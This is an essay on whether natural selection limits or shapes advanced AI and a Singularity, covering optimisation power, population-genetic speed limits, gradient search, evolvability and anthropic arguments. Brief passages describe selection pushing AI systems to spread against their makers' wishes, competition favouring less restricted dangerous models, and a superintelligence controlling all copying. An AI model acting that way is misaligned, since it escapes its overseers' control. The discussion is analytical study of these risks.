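# Blind selection and the development of advanced AI: whether evolution can shape or limit a Singularity

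## What blind selection is and why it matters for the Singularity

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable variants in a population become more common than others because their bearers survive or reproduce better. It produced eyes, wings and the human brain without any plan. Blind selection is a wider term for any process in which some variants spread over others because they persist or copy better, and no agent foresees or chooses the result. The variants may be genes, habits, firms or computer programs.

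The Singularity is a hypothetical change in the pace of technological progress that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. Writers on the subject often appeal to evolution, but for opposite purposes. Some think deliberate design will soon far surpass natural selection, which they consider slow and wasteful. Others expect natural selection to act on AI systems as it does on anything that multiplies, whatever the builders intend. Comparing these views requires a way to measure how much a process like evolution accomplishes.

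### Optimisation and intelligence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered such a measure in *Optimization* (2008). He starts from a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. Even reshuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always break it. A process that produces working cars hits a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities, which is what he means by optimisation.

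The target is the set of possible outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached. Its share of all possible outcomes is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance. Opening a lock with 1,024 settings, of which one works, takes 10 bits, and 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

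This calculation does not require a mind. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky treats human thought and natural selection as two kinds of optimisation. In natural selection, the variants have a single implicit ranking, by how efficiently they replicate. He admits that this is an approximation. In biology, variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, and a population that repeats this cycle is not moving up any ranking.

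He defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation by resources makes little sense, and proposed a production function, which relates output to each of several inputs. Yudkowsky mostly conceded. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he called the division "handwaving" and gave a counterexample. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is identical, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion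 times smaller and is probably better designed. He still ranked human engineers above evolution, claiming that with evolution's budget, which he put at 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments, they would make products far superior to biology's. Nobody can run that comparison, so the claim remains a plausible conjecture.

A reader of the same essay raised a different problem. Suppose the task is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, more than producing a pleasant song of the same length. Yet a few lines of code solve it. Yudkowsky replied that the work had gone into finding the short program, and that those two strings really would be the harder target for anyone restricted to random guesses. The measure therefore tells us how rare a solution is, but not how hard it is for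 a particular kind of searcher to find. This matters for evolution, which moves by small steps between similar designs and needs a path of such steps to follow.

People disagree about evolution's power partly because some focus on one half of Yudkowsky's fraction, the extraordinary things evolution has produced, while others focus on the other half, the enormous resources it used to produce them.

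### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when selection occurs, reducing Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change. Fitness here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

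Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers two reformulations. In the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he recommends reading a later version of it as a conditional statement: if a population has these features, it will evolve. "Evolve" here means only that the proportions of the variants change, not that anything becomes more complex.

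None of the conditions is specific to living things. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so a trait could be passed on by culture instead of genes. They also do not require scarcity or struggle. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

He could also cite an experiment with bare molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that made up 1% of the RNA would grow to half of it in about 26 minutes.

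A smaller advantage gives the same result more slowly. Suppose a variant starts as 1% of the population and makes 10% more copies of itself each generation than its only rival. The ratio of the variant to its rival starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The variant reaches 50% when that ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes about 48 generations, since 1.1 to the 48th power is about 97.

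| Generation | Share of the faster copier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | about 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

No one chooses this outcome, and no individual has to compete with another or detect that it has an advantage. At generation 10, the variant is still below 3% of the population. Forty-eight generations take 16 hours for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and 1,200 years for people, at 25 years a generation. This calculation assumes that the population is large enough for luck to average out and that the advantage stays constant.

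The calculation also has no term for whether the variant is useful in any other way. Lewontin counted cancer as natural selection among the cells of a body, in which certain cells escape the normal limits on division, multiply, and crowd out their neighbours. He also described a mould, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle suppresses the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould that contains only the mutant dies, so the two effects limit each other. A population of AI systems could also undergo selection at different levels, with one pressure on programs and another on the companies that run them.

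Lewontin was nonetheless wary of how easily the scheme can be extended. He complained that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on populations, species and communities, but almost no direct evidence for it. Likewise, it is much easier to show that AI systems could meet the three conditions than to show that selection explains much of what they are like.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

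Many Singularity scenarios rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had described the idea as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip their makers.

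Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. A more serious problem is that a machine able to design a better one might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down instead of leading to an intelligence explosion.

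Recursive self-improvement is the current name for AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems. The research organisation Forethought has considered a version in which AI handles the whole development cycle, from framing the research question to testing the new model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Yudkowsky had a more thorough version in mind, in which an AI could rewrite its own code, including the part that does the optimising. He observed that genes almost never improve natural selection itself, with exceptions such as sex and the cell, and that scientists have not redesigned the human brain. He therefore saw an AI with no fixed optimiser as a break with everything since the first replicator.

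Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and may happen in one place or many. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a few years.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" the name for the whole transformation. John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation for a point beyond which ever-faster technical progress would make human affairs unrecognisable. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied it instead to superhuman intelligence, which Vinge thought might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Usage has since narrowed somewhat, and *The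 Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) applies the word to Good's intelligence explosion itself.

### Testing by dying and testing in imagination

Vinge based his expectation of such a rupture on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator". It tests a new design by whether the animals that have it survive. People can instead imagine what would happen if they did something, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running the same simulations at much higher speed would be as far removed from our past as we are from the lower animals.

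The comparison explains well why foresight is efficient, since a person can discard a bad idea after a moment's thought, while selection removes a bad mutation through the death of its carrier. It is weaker as a forecast, because it takes one earlier jump in speed and assumes that another will have consequences of the same size. It also overlooks an advantage of evolution. An imagined trial is only as good as the imaginer's picture of the world, whereas evolution tests what survives in the world itself. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* emphasizes this advantage. It describes fast, clever and possibly misguided learners operating inside a slow outer process that trains and constrains them, such as death, or bankruptcy, which can eliminate even a firm that plans brilliantly.

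### From Butler's machines to three questions

The idea that machines might evolve is more than a century older than Vinge's essay. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) traces a line of descent from the lever to the steamship and from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch, and predicts that machines will one day be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. It ends by urging people to destroy every machine immediately.

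The letter is partly a joke, but Butler described the mechanism carefully. Among machines, he wrote, "subservience to the use of man" plays the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep the useful machines and build more of them. Machines also depended on people to reproduce, and he expected this to continue until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he could hardly imagine. That is easier to imagine now that some programs can copy themselves.

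Since Butler and Vinge, the discussion has run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Evolution produced human intelligence without guidance, which suggests that engineers could produce something like it. The time evolution took may be a clue to how hard that would be and how soon it could happen. The history of life also contains accelerations that look sudden, and Hanson and Yudkowsky spent part of a long debate in late 2008 on what, if anything, these imply about an AI takeoff.

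Researchers disagree about whether selection will shape the character of AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, attributes to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun the view that AI systems will have no drive for dominance because natural selection did not make them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has replied, in effect, that competition among AI systems and their makers will be a form of selection. Vinge had anticipated this argument in outline. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

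A sufficiently powerful superintelligence might end selection by controlling all copying. But if it had rivals or made altered copies of itself, Lewontin's conditions would hold for superintelligent beings as they do for bacteria, and evolution would continue.

If blind selection is weak, deliberate design should overtake it quickly, which makes a fast takeoff more plausible, and a superintelligence could set its own course with little regard for evolutionary pressure. If blind selection is strong, competition will push AI systems towards whatever spreads best, even against their makers' wishes, and a superintelligence would have to keep suppressing new variants or end up subject to them.

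Selection may be poor at inventing things but very effective at sorting them, so someone could reasonably think evolution is hopeless at designing AI systems and still expect it to determine which ones become common. The 10% example concerns only sorting, and assumes that a faster copier already exists.

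## Theory: how powerful selection without foresight can be

In the example of the 10% advantage, the better variant already made up 1% of the population. A real mutation begins as a single copy, and most mutations that help are lost before their advantage can make much difference. By the 1920s geneticists were working out the odds that a helpful mutation survives, and their formulas are the core of the case that blind selection is weak.

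### How long one improvement takes

Yudkowsky makes that case in his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. He considers a mutation whose bearers have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, which is a large advantage for a mutation. The chance that it eventually spreads through the whole population is about 2s, where s is the advantage (here 0.03), so it is about 6% regardless of population size.

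Bad luck eliminates the other 94%. The first carrier may die young, or may have two children and pass the mutation to neither. To derive the figure, suppose the number of copies each copy leaves behind varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s. The chance of lasting success, P, then satisfies 1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P), and for small s the solution is close to 2s. Once a hundred copies exist, the mutation is almost certain to succeed.

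A successful mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through an entire population of size N, because the ratio of bearers to non-bearers, which grows as in the 10% example, has to rise from about 1/N to about N. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, this takes 768 generations. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations, or almost 70,000 years, to spread through a population of a million, which is Yudkowsky's figure for humanity in hunter-gatherer times.

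These times leave out the wait for the mutation to occur. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, so a particular error occurs in a population of a million about once in 100 generations. Each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, so it takes about 17 occurrences on average for one to succeed. That makes the wait roughly 1,700 generations, and the mutation then takes about 920 more to spread.

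Adaptations with several parts take longer still. Suppose that gene B gives a 5% advantage to individuals who also have gene A, and no advantage to anyone else. While only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common. This is why Yudkowsky allows evolution millions of years for a complex new design. An engineer can design one part in anticipation of another, and other engineers can copy the result, whereas an adaptation that evolves in snakes, such as a new venom, does not spread to foxes.

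The standard formulas describe one mutation, or one chain of mutations, at a time. But a population can carry thousands of useful variants at once, so evolution's overall speed depends on how many of them selection can make more common at the same time.

### Haldane's cost and the one-bit limit

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit on how fast natural selection can work in 1957. For one gene to replace another, carriers of the old version must die or fail to reproduce, and a population can survive losing only so many members per generation. He called the total loss the "cost of natural selection".

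The total number of deaths needed to replace the old gene hardly depends on the size of the new gene's advantage, s. If p is the proportion of the population that has the favoured gene, p grows at the rate sp(1 − p). According to *Natural selection and gene substitution*, this equation holds reasonably well whether the population is growing, shrinking or stable. Each generation, the handicap of the old gene removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population. Adding up these losses over the whole replacement gives ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the starting proportion. Because s cancels out, a stronger advantage leads to about the same total deaths over fewer generations.

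For a gene that starts at one in a million, this simple model gives a total loss of about 14 times the population. Haldane, who allowed for paired chromosomes, thought a loss of 30 times the population was typical. If this kind of selection can remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations.

Opponents of evolution have used that figure to argue that humans and chimpanzees differ in too many genes to share an ancestor. *How fast can evolution work?* (2007) answers that Haldane's figure is not a speed limit for all evolution. Many genetic differences have no effect on fitness and spread by chance, without selective deaths. Haldane's reasoning fits best when the environment has changed and a formerly normal gene has become harmful. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein argued that a helpful mutation in an unchanged environment carries no cost of selection. He added that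 if the cost is too high, the population dies out instead of evolving more slowly.

Yudkowsky expressed a similar limit in bits in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also from 2007. If two parents have 16 children and only two breed, selection keeps one child in eight, which is 3 bits. Many mammals have fewer young, and many deaths are due to chance, so he put the usual figure at about one bit per generation for the entire gene pool. R. P. Worden had derived a limit of this order in 1995. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees at least five million years ago. At one bit per generation and 25 years a generation, selection could have added about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, to the human genome in five million years.

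Selection must also remove harmful copying errors. A severe error kills its first bearer, while a mild one may spread to thousands of people before it kills anyone, but in the long run each harmful mutation causes about one death. With one bit of selection available per generation and one error per hundred million letters, Yudkowsky calculated that a mammal can keep at most about a hundred million of the three billion letters in its DNA in working order, or 25 megabytes of information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that, if this was right, either it should be easier than one might think for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes is enough for pretty much anything.

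Yudkowsky then wrote a program to check the calculation, and the program's results did not match it. He left the essay up with a warning and advised readers not to cite his figure.

### What recombination changes

The calculation wrongly treated each death as the removal of one mutation. In a sexual population, children inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so some carry many more harmful mutations than others, and their deaths remove many mutations at once. According to a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, with random mating and perfect removal of the least fit, the amount of information a genome can sustain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. A mutation rate of one in a hundred million would allow roughly 10^16 letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains.

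The physicist David MacKay had already applied similar reasoning to gains. In his model, a genome has G positions, each with a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation if parents mix their genomes (recombination).

The square root comes from the spread that random mixing produces. Suppose there are 10,000 positions, with good and bad versions equally common at each. Individuals have 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. If the less fit half of the population fails to breed, the rest average about 40 more good versions. Their children inherit that higher average and spread out around it again, so the population gains about 40 good versions in one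 generation. In this ideal case it would approach the maximum in about 200 generations, compared with 5,000 generations at one bit per generation.

This removes the one-bit limit as a general law, but real species may fall far short of MacKay's rate. His model assumes that every position contributes to fitness independently. In real organisms, a gene's value often depends on which other genes accompany it, and recombination breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. Worden considers this assumption so unrealistic that he thinks his own limit still stands. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. However, *No Speed Limit For Evolution* faults Worden for neglecting recombination and selection among sperm, which can change a population's genes without any animal dying or failing to breed.

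Other mathematical results tie the speed of selection to the variation available. The mathematician John Baez showed in *Information Geometry 16* that the square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness. In the example of the 10% advantage, the variance is 25 times larger when the two variants are equally common than when the better one makes up 1%, and it falls towards zero as the better one takes over. Selection uses up this variation, so something else has to keep supplying more. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) separates the contribution of selection from that of mutation and derives a bound on how fast selection can change any measured trait.

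### Random trials and gradients

Engineers who train neural networks calculate a gradient, the slope of the network's error with respect to each of its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. They can then change every parameter at once in the direction that reduces the error, instead of waiting for useful mutations. How much this helps depends on the problem.

Suppose a row of switches has one correct setting, and its score is the number of switches in the right position. Blind selection resembles flipping one switch at random and keeping the change if the score goes up.

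| Method | 100 switches | 1,000 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the whole row at random | about 10^30 trials | about 10^301 trials |
| Flip one random switch, keep improvements | about 450 trials | about 6,800 trials |
| Test every switch once, in order | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
| Correct every switch from its slope | 1 step | 1 step |

Keeping improvements makes the search enormously faster, while testing switches in order is only a few times faster than flipping them at random and keeping what helps. But all of this depends on partial credit. If the score is zero until every switch is right, random flipping is no better than guessing, and the gradient is useless too because it is zero almost everywhere.

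In smooth problems, the disadvantage of random trials grows with the number of dimensions, or parameters that can vary. Suppose a searcher at a distance R from the best point in d dimensions takes a step of length r in a random direction. The step spreads over all d dimensions, so typically only about r/√d of it points towards or away from the goal. The rest goes sideways, which takes the searcher farther away by about r²/2R. Even in a favourable direction, the best choice of r therefore gains only about R/2d. That is 0.5% of the remaining distance in 100 dimensions and one part in two million in a million dimensions. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to d, while following the gradient down an evenly curved bowl takes no more steps in a million dimensions than in two.

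The number of trials does not grow this way if most dimensions are irrelevant. Suppose a system has a million parameters, but its performance depends on only ten of them. Random changes to the others have no effect, so the search is as easy as one in ten dimensions. Large neural networks may be partly like this, which would help explain how evolutionary search can train language models with billions of parameters.

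An engineer can calculate a gradient only if performance is a smooth function of the parameters and she has a formula or program for it. For example, nobody can calculate the gradient of a firm's survival with respect to its choice of chief executive. Following a gradient also involves no foresight beyond the next step, so the search can stop at a design that is better than similar designs but much worse than a very different one.

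Even a path of steady improvements may be too long for evolution to follow to its end. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) distinguishes easy fitness landscapes, where a population reaches a local peak (a design that no small change could improve) in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where finding a peak takes an infeasible amount of time. Hardness comes from epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. On a hard landscape, a population may keep improving indefinitely without reaching a peak.

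### What blind selection does well

Yudkowsky's own formulas can support the view that evolution is powerful. Raising the population from 100,000 to 500,000 increases the time a 3% improvement takes to spread only from 768 to 875 generations, because that time grows with the logarithm of population size. The larger population also produces mutations five times as often. In a population of a billion with the same error rate, every position in the genome mutates about ten times per generation, so there is almost no wait for a useful change.

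A large population helps much less when two changes are useless separately. The chance that both occur in the same newborn is one in 10^16, so even a population of a billion would wait about ten million generations, unless one change is harmless enough to persist until the other occurs. An engineer who understands why the changes work only together can make both at once.

Yet blind selection works without that understanding, which is often missing. The chemist Leslie Orgel's "second rule", that evolution is cleverer than you are, warned biologists that evolution often finds solutions they have not thought of. The immune system, for example, makes a great variety of white blood cells without any advance information about which viruses the body will meet. Those that happen to bind to an invader multiply, with mutations, and the descendants that bind best multiply further. The body ends up with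 cells that bind precisely to a molecule its ancestors may never have encountered.

Evolution may also improve evolvability, which is the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Development often coordinates the parts of an adaptation, whereas Yudkowsky's account of genes A and B assumes that each part needs its own mutation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) gives the example of a limb. Signals from bone and skin guide muscles into position, nerves grow extra branches and keep only those that reach a target, and blood vessels grow towards cells that need oxygen. A mutation that lengthens a bone therefore does not need matching mutations for the muscles, nerves and vessels.

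The usual view is that selection cannot produce such arrangements for their future usefulness, since it can favour only what helps now. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) look to learning theory for a way round this limit. A neural network trained on past examples can often handle new ones because the old and new examples share a structure.

Watson and colleagues argue that selection on the connections between genes can work in the same way. If long arms and long legs have repeatedly succeeded together, selection can strengthen the genetic links that make them vary together. Later mutations will then tend to change both limbs at once, which helps whenever a new environment again rewards matched limbs. Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry developed the idea further, asking how evolution can learn. The analogy also implies a limit, because past experience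 can mislead a learner when the future has a different structure. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that biologists still disagree about whether natural selection systematically improves evolvability.

In a 2009 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalized the comparison between evolution and learning. He treated an organism as a rule that links conditions to responses, and fitness as the rule's average agreement with an ideal one. He asked which ideal rules a population of reasonable size can approach in a reasonable number of generations. In this framework, evolution is a restricted form of learning because selection acts only on the average result over many situations, not on the details of any one.

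Selection can find some rules, such as "make this protein when chemicals 3, 7 and 12 are all present", at least if every combination of chemicals is equally common. It can't feasibly find a rule like "make this protein when an odd number of the chemicals on a certain list is present". Any two different lists give the same response in exactly half of all combinations, so a list with one mistake scores no better than a list with many, and selection can't favor lists that are nearly right. With 100 chemicals, there are 2^100 possible lists, but a student who can examine individual cases and do algebra would usually need little more than 100 cases to work out the right one. Gradient descent on the average error fails here for much the same reason that evolution does, so its advantage in speed is different from an ability to reason.

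Valiant's result partly supports each side. Blind selection can find an interesting class of rules without understanding any of them, but it leaves some information unused, and no amount of ordinary evolutionary time makes up for that.

Learning within a lifetime is one way around that restriction. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, derives a limit on how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and argues that evolved mechanisms of learning can overcome it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation together go through many billions of steps of learning, while selection on that generation slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. In most species, what the animals learn is lost when they die.

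### Trial and error in thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that thinking is itself a kind of variation and selection. If he was right, the contrast between evolution and design is less sharp. A discovery must go beyond what existing knowledge guarantees, so the discoverer has to try something without knowing whether it will work. Campbell called this process blind variation and selective retention. It needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the ones selected. "Blind" means only that the thinker cannot know beforehand which variation will succeed. She need not pick at random or consider all the options equally likely.

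Campbell regarded abilities such as sight and thought as substitutes for physical trials. Sight lets an animal detect an obstacle without bumping into it, and thought lets a person reject a plan without carrying it out. In his view, earlier blind variation and selection had produced these abilities, and they still worked by trial and error, but on a substitute for the world that was easier to test.

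Campbell's thesis is difficult to refute because it allows any amount of skill in choosing what to try. A chemist who finds the right compound within ten guesses and a machine that finds it after testing a million both fit his description, but the machine needs at least 100,000 times as many trials. Even if every discovery contains a blind step, the speed of discovery depends on how far existing knowledge has already narrowed the options.

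Erden offers biological evidence for a similar view. The developing brain makes more connections than it needs, then keeps the effective ones and removes the rest, much as the immune system keeps the cells that bind to an antigen. He concludes that local variation and selection underlie intelligence, and that any system facing an unpredictable future needs them. This pruning is well established, but evidence about how a brain develops does not show that an adult solving an equation is doing something similar.

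A companion paper with Boi Faltings, *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), extends the comparison to artificial networks. Training begins with many random connection strengths, and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. According to the paper, this is selection, but it happens only once. Evolution keeps adding variation to designs that already work, whereas a network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned from the old one.

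Erden therefore thinks the Singularity is a realistic prospect but doubts that current methods will produce it. He thinks AI must first be able to build on its knowledge without erasing it, as evolution builds on conserved genes. He acknowledges that developers can prevent much of the loss by mixing old examples into new training, but considers this impractical for a machine that encounters millions of situations in the real world. This objection is weaker for a company that keeps all its training data and can retrain its model from time to time.

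Alexander Kruel drew a much more sceptical conclusion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution, since it has goals, thinks ahead, experiments directly, copies other people's solutions and can cross gaps where every intermediate design would be worse. But he maintains that both rely on "dumb luck" for real novelty, which large improvements in intelligence would require. He compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reveals more, but the next discovery may lie farther away. An intelligence explosion needs the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery, and Kruel sees no reason to assume that it would.

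This is a good objection to treating an intelligence explosion as inevitable, but it does not make one unlikely, since Kruel has not measured the distances either. His examples are weaker than his general point. He argues that aircraft still lack the efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds and insects, but aircraft are far faster and carry loads no bird could lift. He also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017 and beat the strongest existing chess program after playing against itself for less than a day.

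A commenter on Kruel's essay suggested that self-improving machines might soon meet diminishing returns, because tasks such as laying out circuits and managing memory include problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. The commenter also noted that the cases found in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Such limits would apply to both blind and intelligent search.

### How experiments could limit a takeoff

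Part of Kruel's argument is practical and does not depend on luck. He says that an intelligent system must rely on slow feedback from its environment to be efficient in the real world. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait just as long for a cell culture to grow or a chip factory to be built.

Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time thinking and 70% waiting for experimental results. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous and changes nothing else, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.4. If discovery needs trials in the world, and the number of trials stays the same, their duration limits how fast takeoff can be.

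Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that the number of experiments would fall. A good experimenter chooses tests that rule out many possibilities at once. Twenty yes-or-no tests that each eliminate half the remaining possibilities can identify one among a million, while checking them one by one would take half a million tests on average. Simulations can replace other trials altogether. If better planning and simulation removed nine-tenths of the experiments in the project above, the waiting would fall from 70% to 7% of the original time, and the research would go 14 times faster. Running experiments side by side would shorten the waiting further.

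How far this can go varies by field. AlphaZero could learn from simulated games because the rules of chess are completely known, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Nobody has comparable rules for the human body, and a simulation cannot reveal facts its makers unknowingly left out. Showing that a drug is safe over five years still takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

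Recursive self-improvement falls between chess and medicine. Many of its trials are training runs on computers, which researchers can run in parallel or try on small models first. But results from small models do not always carry over to large ones, and large runs take time and a lot of hardware. Kruel stressed the hardware, since a machine that needs more computing power must get it from an economy that still moves at human speed.

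## Whether the evolution of human minds shows that AI can be built, and at what cost

Kruel's points about experiments and hardware concern how fast AI could improve. An older argument holds that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build human-level AI.

### The argument and its premises

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and a few decades after the first aeroplanes people had far surpassed these animals. Moravec thought that evolution and engineering face the same basic difficulty, which is that the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts. Both get round it by building in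 stages, as nature did with molecules, cells, organs and animals. He concluded that anything that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design.

Moravec thought the main thing missing was computing power. He estimated that the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as vision, and that the industry could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes this. It says there is no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. The example of evolution does not settle the dispute, because it shows that a suitable design exists but not what that design is.

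Chalmers set out the argument in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers recognised that a critic could reject the second premise by arguing that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. He therefore suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, with extraordinary luck counting as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first now requires that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky.

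Brains show that matter can be intelligent, whatever their origin. Their evolution adds evidence that a search can find an intelligent design, but this evidence is only as strong as the assumption that the search did not depend on extraordinary luck. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it. The bound can be much too high, since people mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission fairly easily and evolution did not. It would be too low if evolution was lucky, or if evolution is better than engineers at some kinds of search.

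Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat the argument more fully in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), where they distinguish two versions of it. The first is that engineers will find a design by some method or other, since the problem can't be all that hard. This version requires a reason for confidence in engineers that comes from outside biology, and anyone confident enough in them does not need the example of evolution. The second is that engineers could run evolution on fast computers, which requires enough computing power. Both versions require that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

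### What our own existence can tell us

Suppose that a series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds on most planets with life, or that only one such planet in 10^1000 gets that far. In either case, everyone who investigates their origins will find that evolution produced their ancestors.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some facts must be true for observers to exist. Nobody could have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve. The bias does not apply to sonar, because people could have evolved on a planet where no animal had it. Its presence on Earth is therefore some evidence that sonar evolves easily.

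Philosophers have proposed two main principles for reasoning about such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people, who knows the set-up, then learns that her room is among the first ten.

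| Principle | Before she learns her room number | After she learns it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

Under SSA, her room number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, compared with only 1% of people after tails. Under SIA, she starts by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and her room number then brings the odds back to even.

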